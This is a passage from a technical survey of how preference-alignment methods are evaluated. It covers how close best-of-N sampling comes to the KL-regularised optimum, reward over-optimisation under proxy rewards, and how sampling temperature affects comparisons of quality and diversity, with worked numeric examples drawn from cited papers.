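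$$(1-\varepsilon)^N\Big[\log N + (N-1)\log(1-\varepsilon) - \tfrac{N-1}{N}\Big] + \big[1-(1-\varepsilon)^N\big]\log\frac{1-(1-\varepsilon)^N}{\varepsilon}$$

In the two-answer example with N = 4, the true KL is 0.46, the estimator gives 0.50 and the simple formula gives 0.64. The paper conjectures, but does not prove, that the estimator's average never falls below the true KL.

### How close best-of-N comes to the limit

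The best attainable win rate has its own tilted policy. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, point out that a win rate against the reference model is simply the average quantile u, so the optimal policy weights each answer by exp(c·u) for some constant c. If rewards are continuous, the result doesn't depend on how they are distributed:

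$$\text{win rate} = \frac{(c-1)e^{c}+1}{c\,(e^{c}-1)}, \qquad \mathrm{KL} = \frac{(c-1)e^{c}+1}{e^{c}-1} - \log\frac{e^{c}-1}{c}$$

At N = 4, best-of-N has a KL of 0.636 and a win rate of 0.800. Setting c to about 4.92 gives the same KL and a win rate of 0.804, so best-of-4 misses the optimum by less than half a percentage point. The table repeats the check for other values of N and adds the expected reward gain for Gaussian rewards, in units of σ:

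| N | KL | Win rate | Best win rate at that KL | Gaussian gain | Best gain at that KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.193 | 0.667 | 0.676 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.636 | 0.800 | 0.804 | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| 10 | 1.403 | 0.909 | 0.910 | 1.54 | 1.67 |
| 100 | 3.615 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 2.51 | 2.69 |
| 10,000 | 8.210 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 3.85 | 4.05 |

Best-of-N is almost optimal for win rate, but for Gaussian rewards its expected gain is 5–9% below the best attainable. This is because best-of-N uses only the ranking of answers. Its weight, u^(N−1), is the same whether the top answer beats the next by a little or a lot, while the optimal weight, exp(r/β), depends on the size of the lead. The two weights match only when the reward is a multiple of log u plus a constant, which happens when most answers score close to a ceiling and a few score far below it.

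Some ways of selecting answers do worse, such as drawing answers until one passes a reward threshold. If a share w of the reference model's answers pass, *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* gives this method's KL as log(1/w) and its win rate as 1 − w/2. At 0.636 nats, the KL of best-of-4, its win rate is 0.735, well below best-of-4's 0.800.

Several papers had already proved, under restrictive assumptions, that best-of-N is nearly optimal for expected reward. Yang and colleagues show that best-of-N and the optimal policy earn the same reward in the limit of very long answers, when N grows exponentially with the allowed KL. Their proof assumes that the model picks each token independently and that the reward is a sum over tokens, neither of which is true of real language models. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) extends the result to models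 in which tokens depend on earlier ones.

For bounded rewards and finite N, Mroueh bounds the distance between the two policies. The bound shrinks with the square root of N but also contains a factor that grows exponentially with 1/β. Because β has to fall as the allowed KL rises, the bound can be very loose. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) notes that the earlier results depend on bounded rewards and regularity conditions. Monteiro Paes and colleagues cite *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) for the opposite result, that best-of-N stays separated from the optimum at finite N. The table shows how both results can be true, since the Gaussian gap never closes completely but is small enough to be hard to see on a plot.

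To compare best-of-N with a training run, it helps to know which β corresponds to which N. For Gaussian rewards, matching the KL gives β = σ/√(2·KL), which is 0.89σ at N = 4 and 0.37σ at N = 100. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) derives a similar approximation directly from N, under what it calls strong assumptions. At N = 100, that approximation gives about 0.42σ.

### The 2026 experiments

Monteiro Paes and colleagues at Apple compared best-of-N, PPO, GRPO and DPO with the estimated limit on two tasks. They used Pythia-1B fine-tuned on Reddit posts for summarisation, and Zephyr-7B, which is also fine-tuned, for safety, with prompts written to provoke harmful answers. They estimated each limit from 10,000 answers per prompt, with β from 0.01 to 10, and ran best-of-N with N up to 10,000. For PPO, GRPO and DPO, they tried 13 to 18 combinations of settings per task and plotted the checkpoints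 of a leading run.

The table gives each method's highest reward gain within the range of KL that the estimated limit covers:

| | Safety (up to 9.14 nats) | Share of limit | Summarisation (up to 7.96 nats) | Share of limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated limit | 2.764 | | 0.387 | |
| Best-of-N | 2.722 | 98% | 0.385 | 99% |
| GRPO | 2.117 | 77% | 0.282 | 73% |
| PPO | 2.084 | 75% | 0.214 | 55% |
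| DPO | 1.690 | 61% | 0.218 | 56% |

Best-of-N lay on or near the limit throughout, and the three training methods lay well below it at every KL tested. For PPO on summarisation, the plotted run had a gain of 0.187, because the two best runs were very noisy.

At the right-hand end of the plot, the estimated limit is roughly the highest reward among 10,000 samples, which is also what best-of-10,000 returns. The two would agree even if the true limit were much higher, so their agreement there is not evidence that best-of-N is optimal. With Gaussian rewards, for example, the true limit at 9.14 nats would be 4.28σ, while the best of 10,000 samples averages 3.85σ. The agreement at low and moderate KL is much better evidence, because the estimate there had already settled by 1,000 samples. Underestimating the limit also can't explain the gap between the training methods and the limit, since a higher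 limit would only widen it.

It is less clear how much of that gap is inherent in the methods. Monteiro Paes and colleagues say it points to a structural limitation. They suggest, without testing either explanation, that the training methods see fewer samples per prompt than best-of-N or that the rewards are poorly calibrated. For the second explanation, they cite work that closed the gap between reinforcement learning and best-of-N by calibrating the reward.

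Tuning may also account for part of the gap. On safety, PPO's highest gain ranged from 0.918 to 2.084 depending on the settings. DPO's best result on safety came from the lowest β and the lowest learning rate in the sweep, so settings outside the sweep may do better. DPO also doesn't use the reward model's scores, so some of its shortfall may come from optimizing for a slightly different target.

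Across five random seeds, the area under the curve was stable on safety, at 4.8–5.1 for PPO and 3.8–4.2 for GRPO. It varied more on summarisation, from 1.7 to 2.4 for PPO and from 1.3 to 2.0 for GRPO. PPO has the larger area on both tasks, although GRPO has the higher peak. The areas are hard to reconcile with the sweep. A curve that never rises above 0.214 has an area of at most 1.7 over 7.96 nats, so the PPO runs with larger areas must have used other settings or a wider range of KL.

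Neither axis of the plot shows how much computation best-of-N takes. Monteiro Paes and colleagues needed an N of almost 10,000 to approach the limit at high KL, and they call an N that large impractical for deployment. One response is to train a single model to imitate best-of-N, as Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2025) do in *BOND*. Gui and colleagues train a model on the best and worst of 8 samples. They use change in answer length as a sign of unwanted drift, and report a much higher win rate than rival methods achieved with a similarly small change.

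### When the reward is a proxy

A policy can attain the highest proxy reward possible for its drift and still do badly on gold reward. If the proxy is the gold reward plus an error e(y), the optimal policy for the proxy is the optimal policy for the gold reward multiplied by exp(e(y)/β) and renormalized. Errors that barely matter under a strong KL penalty can therefore dominate under a weak one. If the proxy overrates an answer by 1, that answer's relative weight grows by a factor of 2.7 at β = 1, 7.4 at β = 0.5 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

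In the three-answer example, suppose that the rewards of 0, 1 and 2 are the proxy's, and that C's gold reward is really 0. Only B is then a good answer, and the average gold reward is the probability of B:

| β | Gold reward, trained on the proxy | Gold reward, trained on the gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.76 |
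| Near 0 | 0 | 1 |

The proxy reward increases with each row of the table, but the gold reward of the policy trained on it rises and then falls, as in the 2022 over-optimisation experiment. This happens even with perfect optimisation, so a better algorithm wouldn't prevent it.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues say that the gap between the two policies grows exponentially with the error and with 1/β. That is true of the weights, but the loss can't exceed the range of the gold reward, which is 1 in this example. They also prove that small errors do little harm when rewards are bounded, but the worst-case constant in their bound is about 5 billion for rewards between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1.

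An error that is the same for every answer to a prompt has no effect, because Z cancels it. Errors in the difference between groups of answers are more dangerous, and preference data may not reveal them. If people compare answers that use a search tool only with each other, and do the same for answers that don't, a reward model can fit every comparison perfectly and still misjudge the difference between the two groups by any amount. Averaging several reward models reduces their independent errors by a factor of the square root of their number, but leaves the errors they share. The paper derives these results but does not test them in its experiments.

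The sampling procedure can show the effect before any training. Weight the reference model's answers by exp(proxy/β) as before, but average their gold rewards instead of their proxy rewards. The result estimates the gold reward of a policy that optimises the proxy perfectly, so one can compare candidate reward models this way. (The paper's definition of the estimator swaps the two rewards in one term, but its proof has them the right way round.)

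### What the limit takes as fixed

Each limit holds only for the reward, reference model and measure of drift used to compute it, so a limit computed from the proxy doesn't show how a method should perform under a separate judge. The win-rate limit above likewise holds only when the training reward is the judge and the reference model is the opponent. Even a policy that reaches that limit may not be good enough. Monteiro Paes and colleagues give the example of an answer that opens with a refusal and then supplies the harmful instructions anyway, which might beat a directly harmful answer but would still be unsafe.

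The reference model's sampling settings, the length cap and the prompts also have to match those of the methods on the plot. No method can exceed the true limit, so if one appears above the plotted limit, the limit probably came from too few samples, or the method's KL is too low because someone used a biased estimator or measured it from another model, as in DAR's plots.

The mean of exp(r/β) must also be finite and reasonably easy to estimate. If a very rare answer has an extremely high reward, the true limit may depend almost entirely on an answer that no sample contains, and the estimate will keep rising as the sample grows.

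Finally, the limit allows any distribution over answers, chosen separately for each prompt. A real network uses the same parameters for every prompt and may be unable to represent the optimal policy, so training may not be able to close the whole gap to the limit. The limit also does not show how varied the answers could be at each level of quality.

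## Setting the sampling temperature

Varying the sampling temperature is the least compute-intensive way to trace a curve of quality against diversity, because it needs no further training. Many comparisons still test every model at a single temperature, so a difference between two methods may come from that setting alone.

Suppose that a prompt has three possible answers, with rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0, and that two models give them these probabilities at temperature 1:

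| Model | Best answer | Fair answer | Bad answer | Average reward | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.68 | 1.03 |
| B | 0.658 | 0.237 | 0.105 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

B's probabilities are A's, squared and rescaled, which is what sampling A at temperature 0.5 produces. Sampling B at temperature 2 gives back A exactly. So although B has higher reward and less variety than A when both are sampled at temperature 1, the two models offer the same set of trade-offs, and lowering A's temperature would have given B's reward without any training.

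### The origin of the temperature sweep

A temperature sweep samples each model at many temperatures, measures quality and diversity at each one, and compares the resulting curves. Models A and B would have the same curve.

*Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) proposed the sweep to settle a dispute about text generators. Researchers were then training many generators as generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network writes text and a second tries to tell it from real text. Several papers reported that GANs wrote better sentences than ordinary language models trained to predict the next word.

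One common test used artificial text from an "oracle", a small network with fixed random parameters. The oracle's probabilities are known exactly, so researchers can score a generated sentence by its negative log probability under the oracle. Lower scores are better:

| Generator | Score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model, temperature 1 | 9.40 |
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| RankGAN | 8.25 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
| IRL | 6.91 |
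| Ordinary model, temperature 0.4 | 5.50 |
| Ordinary model, temperature 0.001 | 4.58 |

The ordinary model scored lower than every rival at temperature 1 and higher than all of them at 0.4. It scored best at 0.001, where it writes the same sentence over and over, so the test gave high scores to repetitive output.

Caccia and colleagues then added a measure of diversity and tested a range of temperatures. On the oracle's text, the ordinary model beat the GANs at every level of diversity, and only a related method called cooperative training matched it. The result was the same on real news text. At temperature 0.8, for example, the ordinary model beat LeakGAN on both quality (BLEU of 0.32 versus 0.27) and diversity (Self-BLEU of 0.41 versus 0.51, where lower means more diverse). Extra tuning can't explain its lead, because the researchers tried 300 configurations of their own GAN and only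 50 of the ordinary model.

They also found that the GAN's entropy dropped as soon as the adversarial phase of training began. At least part of the apparent improvement in writing was therefore the effect of a lower temperature, which anyone could have applied to the ordinary model without further training.

A temperature sweep doesn't correct for a bad measure of quality, though. When Caccia and colleagues set the temperature so that the ordinary model's BLEU score matched that of real news text, its sentences often made no sense. To get consistently good sentences, they had to lower the temperature until the BLEU score was twice that of the real text.

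*Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language* (2026) compares generators at temperature 1 by default, but also tests each one across a range of temperatures. It does so because a common quality score, based on how predictable the text is to another model, can look good even when entropy has collapsed.

### Curves that cross

If one model's curve is higher at every level of diversity, it is the better model. If the curves cross, the better model depends on how much diversity the user needs. Caccia and colleagues point out that you can't tell these cases apart from one result per model. When one model has higher quality and the other has more diversity, their curves may or may not cross.

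A single temperature can be even more misleading than that, because one model can win on both axes although the curves cross. Take two more invented models, with the same three rewards:

| Model | Best answer | Fair answer | Bad answer | Average reward | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| D | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.95 |

At temperature 1, D has both more reward and more entropy. But C's most probable answer is the best one and D's is only fair, so C gains more from a low temperature:

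| Entropy | Reward of C | Reward of D |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.66 (temperature 1) | 0.73 (temperature 0.8) |
| 0.51 | 0.83 (temperature 0.43) | 0.68 (temperature 0.1) |

D is better for someone who wants varied answers, and C is better for someone who wants a reliable one.

### Win rates of DPO and PPO

Sampling temperature can affect an aligned model's measured quality more than the choice of training method does. Rafailov and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts and sampled it at temperatures from 0 to 1. GPT-4 compared each summary with one written by a person. At temperature 0, DPO won about 61% of the comparisons and PPO won 57%, its highest rate. At high temperatures, PPO's win rate could fall to that of the original GPT-J model, which had no training for the task, while DPO's changed much less.

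People saw the same decline. The researchers asked volunteers to compare summaries from several models with PPO's summaries at temperature 0:

| Model compared with PPO at temperature 0 | Share of human judgements won |
|---|---|
| DPO, temperature 0.25 | 58% |
| SFT, temperature 0.25 | 43% |
| PPO, temperature 1 | 17% |

The PPO model at temperature 1 lost to itself at temperature 0 far more heavily than the SFT model at temperature 1 lost to itself at 0. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these figures imply that the SFT model at 0.25 would beat the PPO model at 1 about 79% of the time. Anyone comparing the models at those two settings would have concluded that PPO training made the summaries worse.

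DPO's advantage over PPO is more robust. Rafailov and colleagues also tested both models on news articles, which neither had trained on. DPO led by 36% to 26% at temperature 0 and by 31% to 23% at 0.25.

The reason for DPO's steadiness is less clear. A model's quality can hold up at temperature 1 because its less probable answers are also good, or because it almost never gives them. The paper reports no diversity scores for the summaries, so its results don't show which explanation is right. The paper's plot of reward against KL doesn't help, since it comes from the film-review task and a different model. Measuring diversity at the same temperatures would have shown whether DPO had a better trade-off or just a sharper distribution.

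### Several methods at two temperatures

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026) provides a wider test. The researchers trained an SFT version of LLaMA-7B with PPO, DPO and two newer methods, Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) and odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO). KTO learns from single answers marked good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs. ORPO combines supervised fine-tuning with a preference term and has no reference model. The researchers sampled every model at temperatures of 0.1 and 1.0 and used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as judge.

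On prompts like those used in training, the order from best to worst was:

| Measure | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity | KTO, DPO, ORPO, PPO, SFT | ORPO, PPO, DPO, SFT, KTO |
| Factuality | ORPO, KTO, DPO, PPO, SFT | KTO, ORPO and PPO (tied), DPO, SFT |
| Conciseness | SFT, ORPO, PPO, DPO, KTO | PPO, ORPO, SFT, DPO, KTO |
| Safety | DPO, KTO, PPO, ORPO, SFT | DPO, KTO, PPO, ORPO, SFT |

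(For the safety row, DPO's score at 1.0 is taken as 0.986. One table prints 0.966, but the differences between test sets that the paper reports imply the higher figure.)

KTO went from the most diverse model to the least when the temperature changed, but the order for safety stayed the same, including on two sets of unfamiliar harmful prompts. This is probably because the gaps between methods were much larger for safety than for diversity. On one of those two sets, safety scores at temperature 1.0 ranged from 0.60 for SFT to 0.92 for DPO, and no method's score changed by more than 0.02 between the temperatures. Diversity scores differed by less than 0.03 between methods at either temperature, while raising the temperature added about 0.3 to all of them, so small differences in how methods respond to temperature were enough to reverse the order. Similarly, SFT, ORPO and PPO had close scores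 for conciseness and changed places, while DPO and KTO scored much lower at both temperatures.

The change in temperature also affects whether preference training appears to reduce diversity. The SFT model had the lowest diversity score on all four sets of harmless prompts at temperature 0.1, but on none of them at 1.0. Someone who tested only at 0.1 would conclude that preference training increases diversity.

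Part of this comes from how the score combines wording and meaning. Janiak and colleagues describe it as the average of three measures, but on the prompts like those in training their figures match the average of only two, cosine distance and EAD. The separate scores, which Janiak and colleagues also printed in the 2025 version of the paper, show where KTO's change comes from:

| Model | Cosine distance at 0.1 | Cosine distance at 1.0 | EAD at 0.1 | EAD at 1.0 |
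|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.069 | 0.258 | 0.201 | 0.680 |
| DPO | 0.069 | 0.246 | 0.235 | 0.702 |
| KTO | 0.069 | 0.216 | 0.255 | 0.701 |

At 0.1 the three models have identical cosine distances, so KTO leads only because its wording is more varied. At 1.0 its answers are the most alike in meaning. A very low temperature makes almost any model repetitive and so hides differences in semantic diversity. (PPO is missing from this table because its scores at 0.1 conflict between two of the paper's tables. By the higher figure, it would come a very close second to KTO on overall diversity at 0.1.)

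Temperature affects best-of-N for a different reason, because choosing among answers only helps when they differ. On one set of harmful prompts, the SFT model gave harmful answers 91% of the time at temperatures of both 0.1 and 1.0. Choosing the best of 16 answers reduced this to 88% at 0.1 and 74% at 1.0. Testing best-of-N at a low temperature therefore understates its benefit.

In 2025 Janiak and colleagues concluded that tuning the temperature could largely make up for alignment's effect on diversity, and in 2026 they changed "largely" to "partially". The change was right, but even "partially" goes beyond what the experiment showed. At temperature 1, KTO's cosine distance was below the SFT model's, so closing the gap would require sampling KTO at a higher temperature. The study didn't test temperatures above 1, so it doesn't show how much quality would be lost.

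### When a higher temperature hardly helps

Temperature can't do much for a model that has become almost certain of each choice. Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, tested this on tic-tac-toe and three variants of it, for which a program can compute or closely approximate the best moves. They took the released version of Qwen3-8B, which already follows instructions, and fine-tuned it on one good move for each position, even where several were equally good. They then let both versions play at temperatures of 0.3, 0.8 and 1.3, and measured the entropy of the games:

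| Change in temperature | Entropy gained, released model | Entropy gained, fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.8 | 0.727 | 0.088 |
| 0.8 to 1.3 | 0.481 | 0.059 |

Over the whole range, the fine-tuned model gained about an eighth as much as the released one. Its gain from 0.8 to 1.3 was barely distinguishable from zero, with a 95% interval from −0.003 to 0.120.

The arithmetic of temperature explains this. If a model choosing between two moves gives them probabilities of 70% and 30% at temperature 1, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.3 raises the entropy of its choice from 0.22 to 0.64. If it gives them 99.9% and 0.1%, the entropy rises only from about 0 to 0.03. Bringing the second model back to a 70:30 split would take a temperature of about 8. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, most of them wrong, so at that temperature it would mostly write nonsense.

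The models could have kept much of the lost variety and still played well. If a position has four equally good moves, a perfect player can choose among them at random, which gives an entropy of two bits. Sha and colleagues calculated the highest entropy possible at each level of accuracy and found that ordinary fine-tuning left the models well below that limit, often after only a few passes through the data. Training on all the best moves kept much more variety.

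The study covers one model, small games and supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't show that preference training has the same effect. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) found that general-purpose models are similarly resistant to temperature when they rate emotions. Raising the temperature changed the effective number of response categories by less than 0.5 for most models, and the changes were mostly not significant.

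A comparison should report when a model's curve is short. If diversity barely changes between temperatures of 0.3 and 1.3, users can't recover variety by adjusting the temperature.

### Which temperature answers which question

There are five reasonable ways to set the temperature, and each answers a different question:

| Choice | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Same temperature for all | What changes if someone swaps one model for another and leaves the settings alone? | Mixes up the method with how sharp its distribution is |
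| Each model's recommended temperature | What will most users get? | Developers may have chosen by different criteria |
| Each model's best temperature | How well can each model do on a stated task? | The best value depends on the task |
| Matched entropy | Which model is better at this level of variety? | The ranking may differ at another level |
| Full sweep | Which model is better at each level of variety? | Takes the most computing |

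The same temperature can affect different models very differently, although using one temperature for all of them is the usual choice and looks the fairest. In *Expressing Social Emotions*, every proprietary model gave coherent answers at a temperature of 1.5, but the open models broke the required format so often that the researchers had to discard over 70% of their answers. Even models trained from the same starting point can differ in sharpness, as A and B do.

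Recommended temperatures are a natural choice for someone deciding which model to deploy. They are less useful for comparing training methods, because a developer may have picked a low value for accuracy or a high one for variety. When the recommendations differ, testing at both values shows how much the results depend on the choice. Karouzos and colleagues did this for the Olmo 3 base model.

A model's best temperature depends on how its users will choose among its answers. Suppose that a test has two problems, and that a model solves them at these rates:

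| Temperature | Easy problem | Hard problem | pass@1 | pass@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |
| High | 50% | 10% | 30% | 94% |

The low temperature is better for one attempt, and the high temperature is better for twenty attempts. In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) measured this effect in four open models on code, mathematics and questions about what people believe. They typically drew 1,500 answers to each question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, from 0.075 to 4.2. For nearly every question, the success rate had a single peak, either at zero or at a positive temperature.

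They then calculated how best to divide a given number of attempts among temperatures. For some numbers of attempts, this mixture did about 10% better than any one fixed temperature, but most of the advantage disappeared once they chose the single temperature to suit the number of attempts. Comparisons by pass@1 and pass@64 should therefore each use their own temperature. Tuning the temperature for pass@1 and then reporting pass@64 probably understates every model's result, though not necessarily by the same amount.

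Orly and colleagues also explain why the tuning questions needn't closely match the test questions. Models solve very easy questions at almost any temperature and very hard ones at none, so the best temperature depends mainly on questions that take about as many attempts as the budget allows. When the team randomly distorted the mix of difficulties before choosing temperatures, even severe distortions usually reduced performance by less than 10%. Researchers can therefore choose each model's temperature on separate questions, which avoids picking the value that happened to do best on the test itself.

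If quality is the only criterion, the best temperature may be 0, as it was for both DPO and PPO on summaries. But the model then gives the same answer to a prompt every time, so a temperature of 0 makes no sense for a plot of quality against diversity.

Matching entropy means adjusting each model's temperature until the models are equally varied, then comparing quality. In the first example, this would set B's temperature to 2 and show that the models are identical. The entropy of whole answers is the average of −log p over sampled answers, where p is the answer's probability at the temperature in use. Like KL, it grows with length, so a model that writes long answers can match another's total entropy while varying less at each word. Matching on the diversity measure used for the plot avoids this problem. With either kind of match, comparing at one level isn't enough, because the better model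 can change with the level. For example, D beats C at an entropy of 0.90 but loses to it at 0.51.

A full sweep is best for claims about training methods because it includes every matched comparison within the range the curves share. The other choices are defensible when a paper is about the narrower question they address.

### Running a sweep

Sumita and colleagues used eleven temperatures, from 0 to 2.0 in steps of 0.2, which is a sensible default. With 500 prompts and 16 answers to each, this would require 88,000 answers per model, but temperature 0 needs only one answer per prompt, so the total is 80,500. Generating them usually takes much less compute than training the model again.

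The range of temperatures matters more than the spacing between them. Caccia and colleagues stopped lowering the temperature on news text when the output became so repetitive that a model trained on it predicted text no better than word frequencies alone would. The sweep should continue upward until the answers are too poor to be useful or as varied as those of the most diverse model in the comparison. Aligned models often need higher temperatures than base models to reach the same diversity, so limiting every model to a temperature of 1 may leave little overlap between the curves.

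Answers that break the required format should count as failures. Discarding them makes quality at high temperatures look better than it is, because only the correctly formatted answers are scored.

Other sampling settings need to be fixed and reported. Top-p and min-p both remove improbable tokens, so they change the effect of a given temperature. The temperature used to generate answers during reinforcement learning also matters. Caccia and colleagues trained 30 GANs that differed only in training temperature. Those trained at higher temperatures produced less varied text when sampled normally, because they had adapted to the higher temperature. If the same happens with PPO or GRPO, which it could, two runs with different training temperatures would differ in sharpness for reasons unrelated to the algorithm. Sweeping the temperature at test time would largely correct for this.

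Even a full temperature sweep covers only one way of trading quality for variety. Caccia and colleagues note that lowering the temperature token by token removes too much variety at the start of a sentence. They got slightly better trade-offs by discarding sentences to which the model assigned low probability, but this became exponentially slower as they raised the threshold. A temperature curve is therefore a practical standard for comparing models, though other samplers may achieve a better trade-off with the same model.

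### KL and quality at the same temperature

Changing the sampling temperature changes the policy, and therefore its KL divergence from the reference model. If a plot pairs KL measured at temperature 1 with win rates measured at temperature 0, each point combines measurements of two different policies.

Suppose that A is the reference model and B the trained model:

| Temperature of B | Average reward | KL from A |
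|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.68 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.057 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.316 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.693 |

Measuring KL at temperature 1 and reward at temperature 0 would put B at a KL of 0.057 and a reward of 1.00. No policy can reach that point, because with A as the reference model, the highest reward attainable at a KL of 0.057 is about 0.80. The error also favours some methods over others, because a model whose distribution is already sharp at temperature 1 changes less when sampled at temperature 0.

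To measure KL at another temperature, one has to use that temperature both to sample the answers and to compute the trained model's probabilities. Software may return the probabilities for temperature 1 regardless of the sampling temperature. If one sampled B's answers at 0.5 but used its probabilities at 1, the estimate would be 0.20 instead of 0.32. The reference model normally stays at temperature 1, and its temperature should be the same for every method, since lowering it would change every KL on the plot.

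The simplest choice is to measure reward and KL at temperature 1, where the standard training objective defines its KL penalty. If users will run the model at a lower temperature, the plot can include a second set of points with both measured at that temperature.

### Hosted models with a fixed temperature

A temperature sweep requires control over the sampler, which some companies no longer give users. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 doesn't support temperature, top-p or top-k (a limit on how many tokens the sampler considers), and setting them has no effect. Users reported in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, that GPT-5 returned an error for any temperature other than 1. In another thread, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a user found that GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano had the same restriction but that the chat version accepted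 other values. The later GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 accept a temperature only with reasoning switched off. Since the rules differ even within one family, researchers have to check the exact model and mode they plan to test.

A temperature setting that the service ignores is more dangerous than one it rejects, because the sweep will appear to run normally even though every point comes from the same distribution and any differences between points are noise. A quick test is to request 20 answers to an open-ended prompt at the lowest temperature and 20 at the highest. If the two sets are equally varied, the setting may have had no effect, although a very certain model would give the same result.

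Comparisons of training methods mostly use open-weight models, so these restrictions seldom affect them. When one model does have a fixed temperature, it contributes a single point, which can be compared with the curve from a temperature sweep of the other model. If the curve passes above the point, the other model gives better answers at that level of diversity. If it passes below, the fixed model does, but nobody outside the company can tell how it would compare at other levels.

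## Testing whether a method does better than raising the temperature

A method meant to preserve diversity should do better than the simplest alternative, which is to sample an ordinary aligned model at a higher temperature. When the two produce equally varied answers, the ones sampled at a higher temperature are often worse, because long answers start to become incoherent at temperatures only a little above 1.

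### Why heat breaks long answers

Ordinary, or token-level, temperature flattens each next-token distribution separately. This helps the least likely tokens most, and nearly all of those are unsuitable. Suppose that at each step 10 suitable tokens share 99.9% of the probability equally, and 10,000 unsuitable ones share the other 0.1%:

| Temperature | Chance that a token is unsuitable | Chance that 100 tokens are all suitable |
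|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 90% |
| 1.2 | 1.0% | 37% |
| 1.5 | 9.1% | 0.007% |

A real model may do worse than this, because each odd token becomes part of the text it continues from. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) includes a two-sentence story about a doctor, sampled at a temperature of 1.4, that breaks down into fragments of code before its second sentence ends.

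Some samplers limit the damage from a high temperature without extra compute. Min-p, for example, removes every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. With that fraction set to a tenth, it would remove all the unsuitable tokens in the example, even at a temperature of 1.5. An aligned model sampled at a high temperature with min-p is therefore a harder baseline to beat than one sampled with temperature alone.

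### Temperature for whole answers

Sequence-level temperature raises the probability of each whole answer to the power 1/T, then rescales. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, prove that this is the best way to change a model's entropy if the aim is to stay close to the original model. Of all distributions with a given entropy, the one with the smallest reverse KL from the original P has the form

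$$Q_T(y) = \frac{P(y)^{1/T}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'} P(y')^{1/T}$$

A short proof starts from the fact that a KL divergence is never negative. For any distribution Q with entropy K,

$$0 \le \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q_T) = -K - \tfrac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}_Q[\log P] + \log Z$$

so the average of log P under Q is at most T(log Z − K), and only Q_T reaches that value. Since KL(Q‖P) equals −K minus the same average, Q_T also has the lowest KL. Zhang and colleagues state the result for temperatures between 0 and 1, which cool the model, but the argument holds for heating too.

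They also show that token-level temperature can't reproduce this distribution. Suppose an answer is equally likely to begin with A or B, and each beginning has two possible endings. The endings have probabilities of 80% and 20% after A, and 50% each after B. Token-level temperature leaves the first choice at 50:50 at any value. But with a sequence-level temperature of 0.5, the answer begins with A 58% of the time, because A leads to the most probable whole answer.

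Raising the temperature can change more than the first choice. In another example, half of a model's answers begin with A and half with B. After A, the model produces one common ending 60% of the time and each of 40 rare endings 1% of the time. After B, it produces two endings with equal probability.

| Sampling | Common A answer | Each B answer | 40 rare answers together | Entropy | KL from original |
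|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 2.11 | 0 |
| Token-level, T = 2 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 2.81 | 0.20 |
| Sequence-level, T = 1.33 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 2.81 | 0.11 |
| Sequence-level, T = 2 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.65 | 3.42 | 0.47 |

Token-level heating makes the most probable answer a third as likely as either B answer. Sequence-level heating never changes the order of answers, and at the same entropy it stays closer to the original. But it barely reduces the share of rare answers, from 42% to 40%, so it would offer little protection if those answers were nonsense. At T = 2, sequence-level temperature changes this model far more than token-level temperature does, so comparing them at equal temperatures is little help in judging which is better.

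Z is hard to compute because it is a sum over every possible answer. For cooling, one can avoid computing it by drawing answers from the model and keeping each with a probability proportional to P^(1/T − 1). Zhang and colleagues built a sampler this way and tested it on GPT-2, where it did worse than each of three token-by-token samplers in a comparison using more than 38,000 paired human ratings.

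They offer two explanations. People preferred text sampled at a token-level temperature of 0.7 to ordinary samples of equal probability, so choosing good tokens one at a time seems to help beyond its effect on the text's total probability. The sampler also discarded the most probable sentences, which tend to be repetitive, and its fixed cutoff removed nearly half the samples for some prompts. The method that stays closest to the original model is therefore not necessarily the best.

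This trick fails above T = 1 because the required weight grows without limit as answers become less probable. Getting the effect there takes another approach, such as training.

### Why the usual penalty concentrates answers

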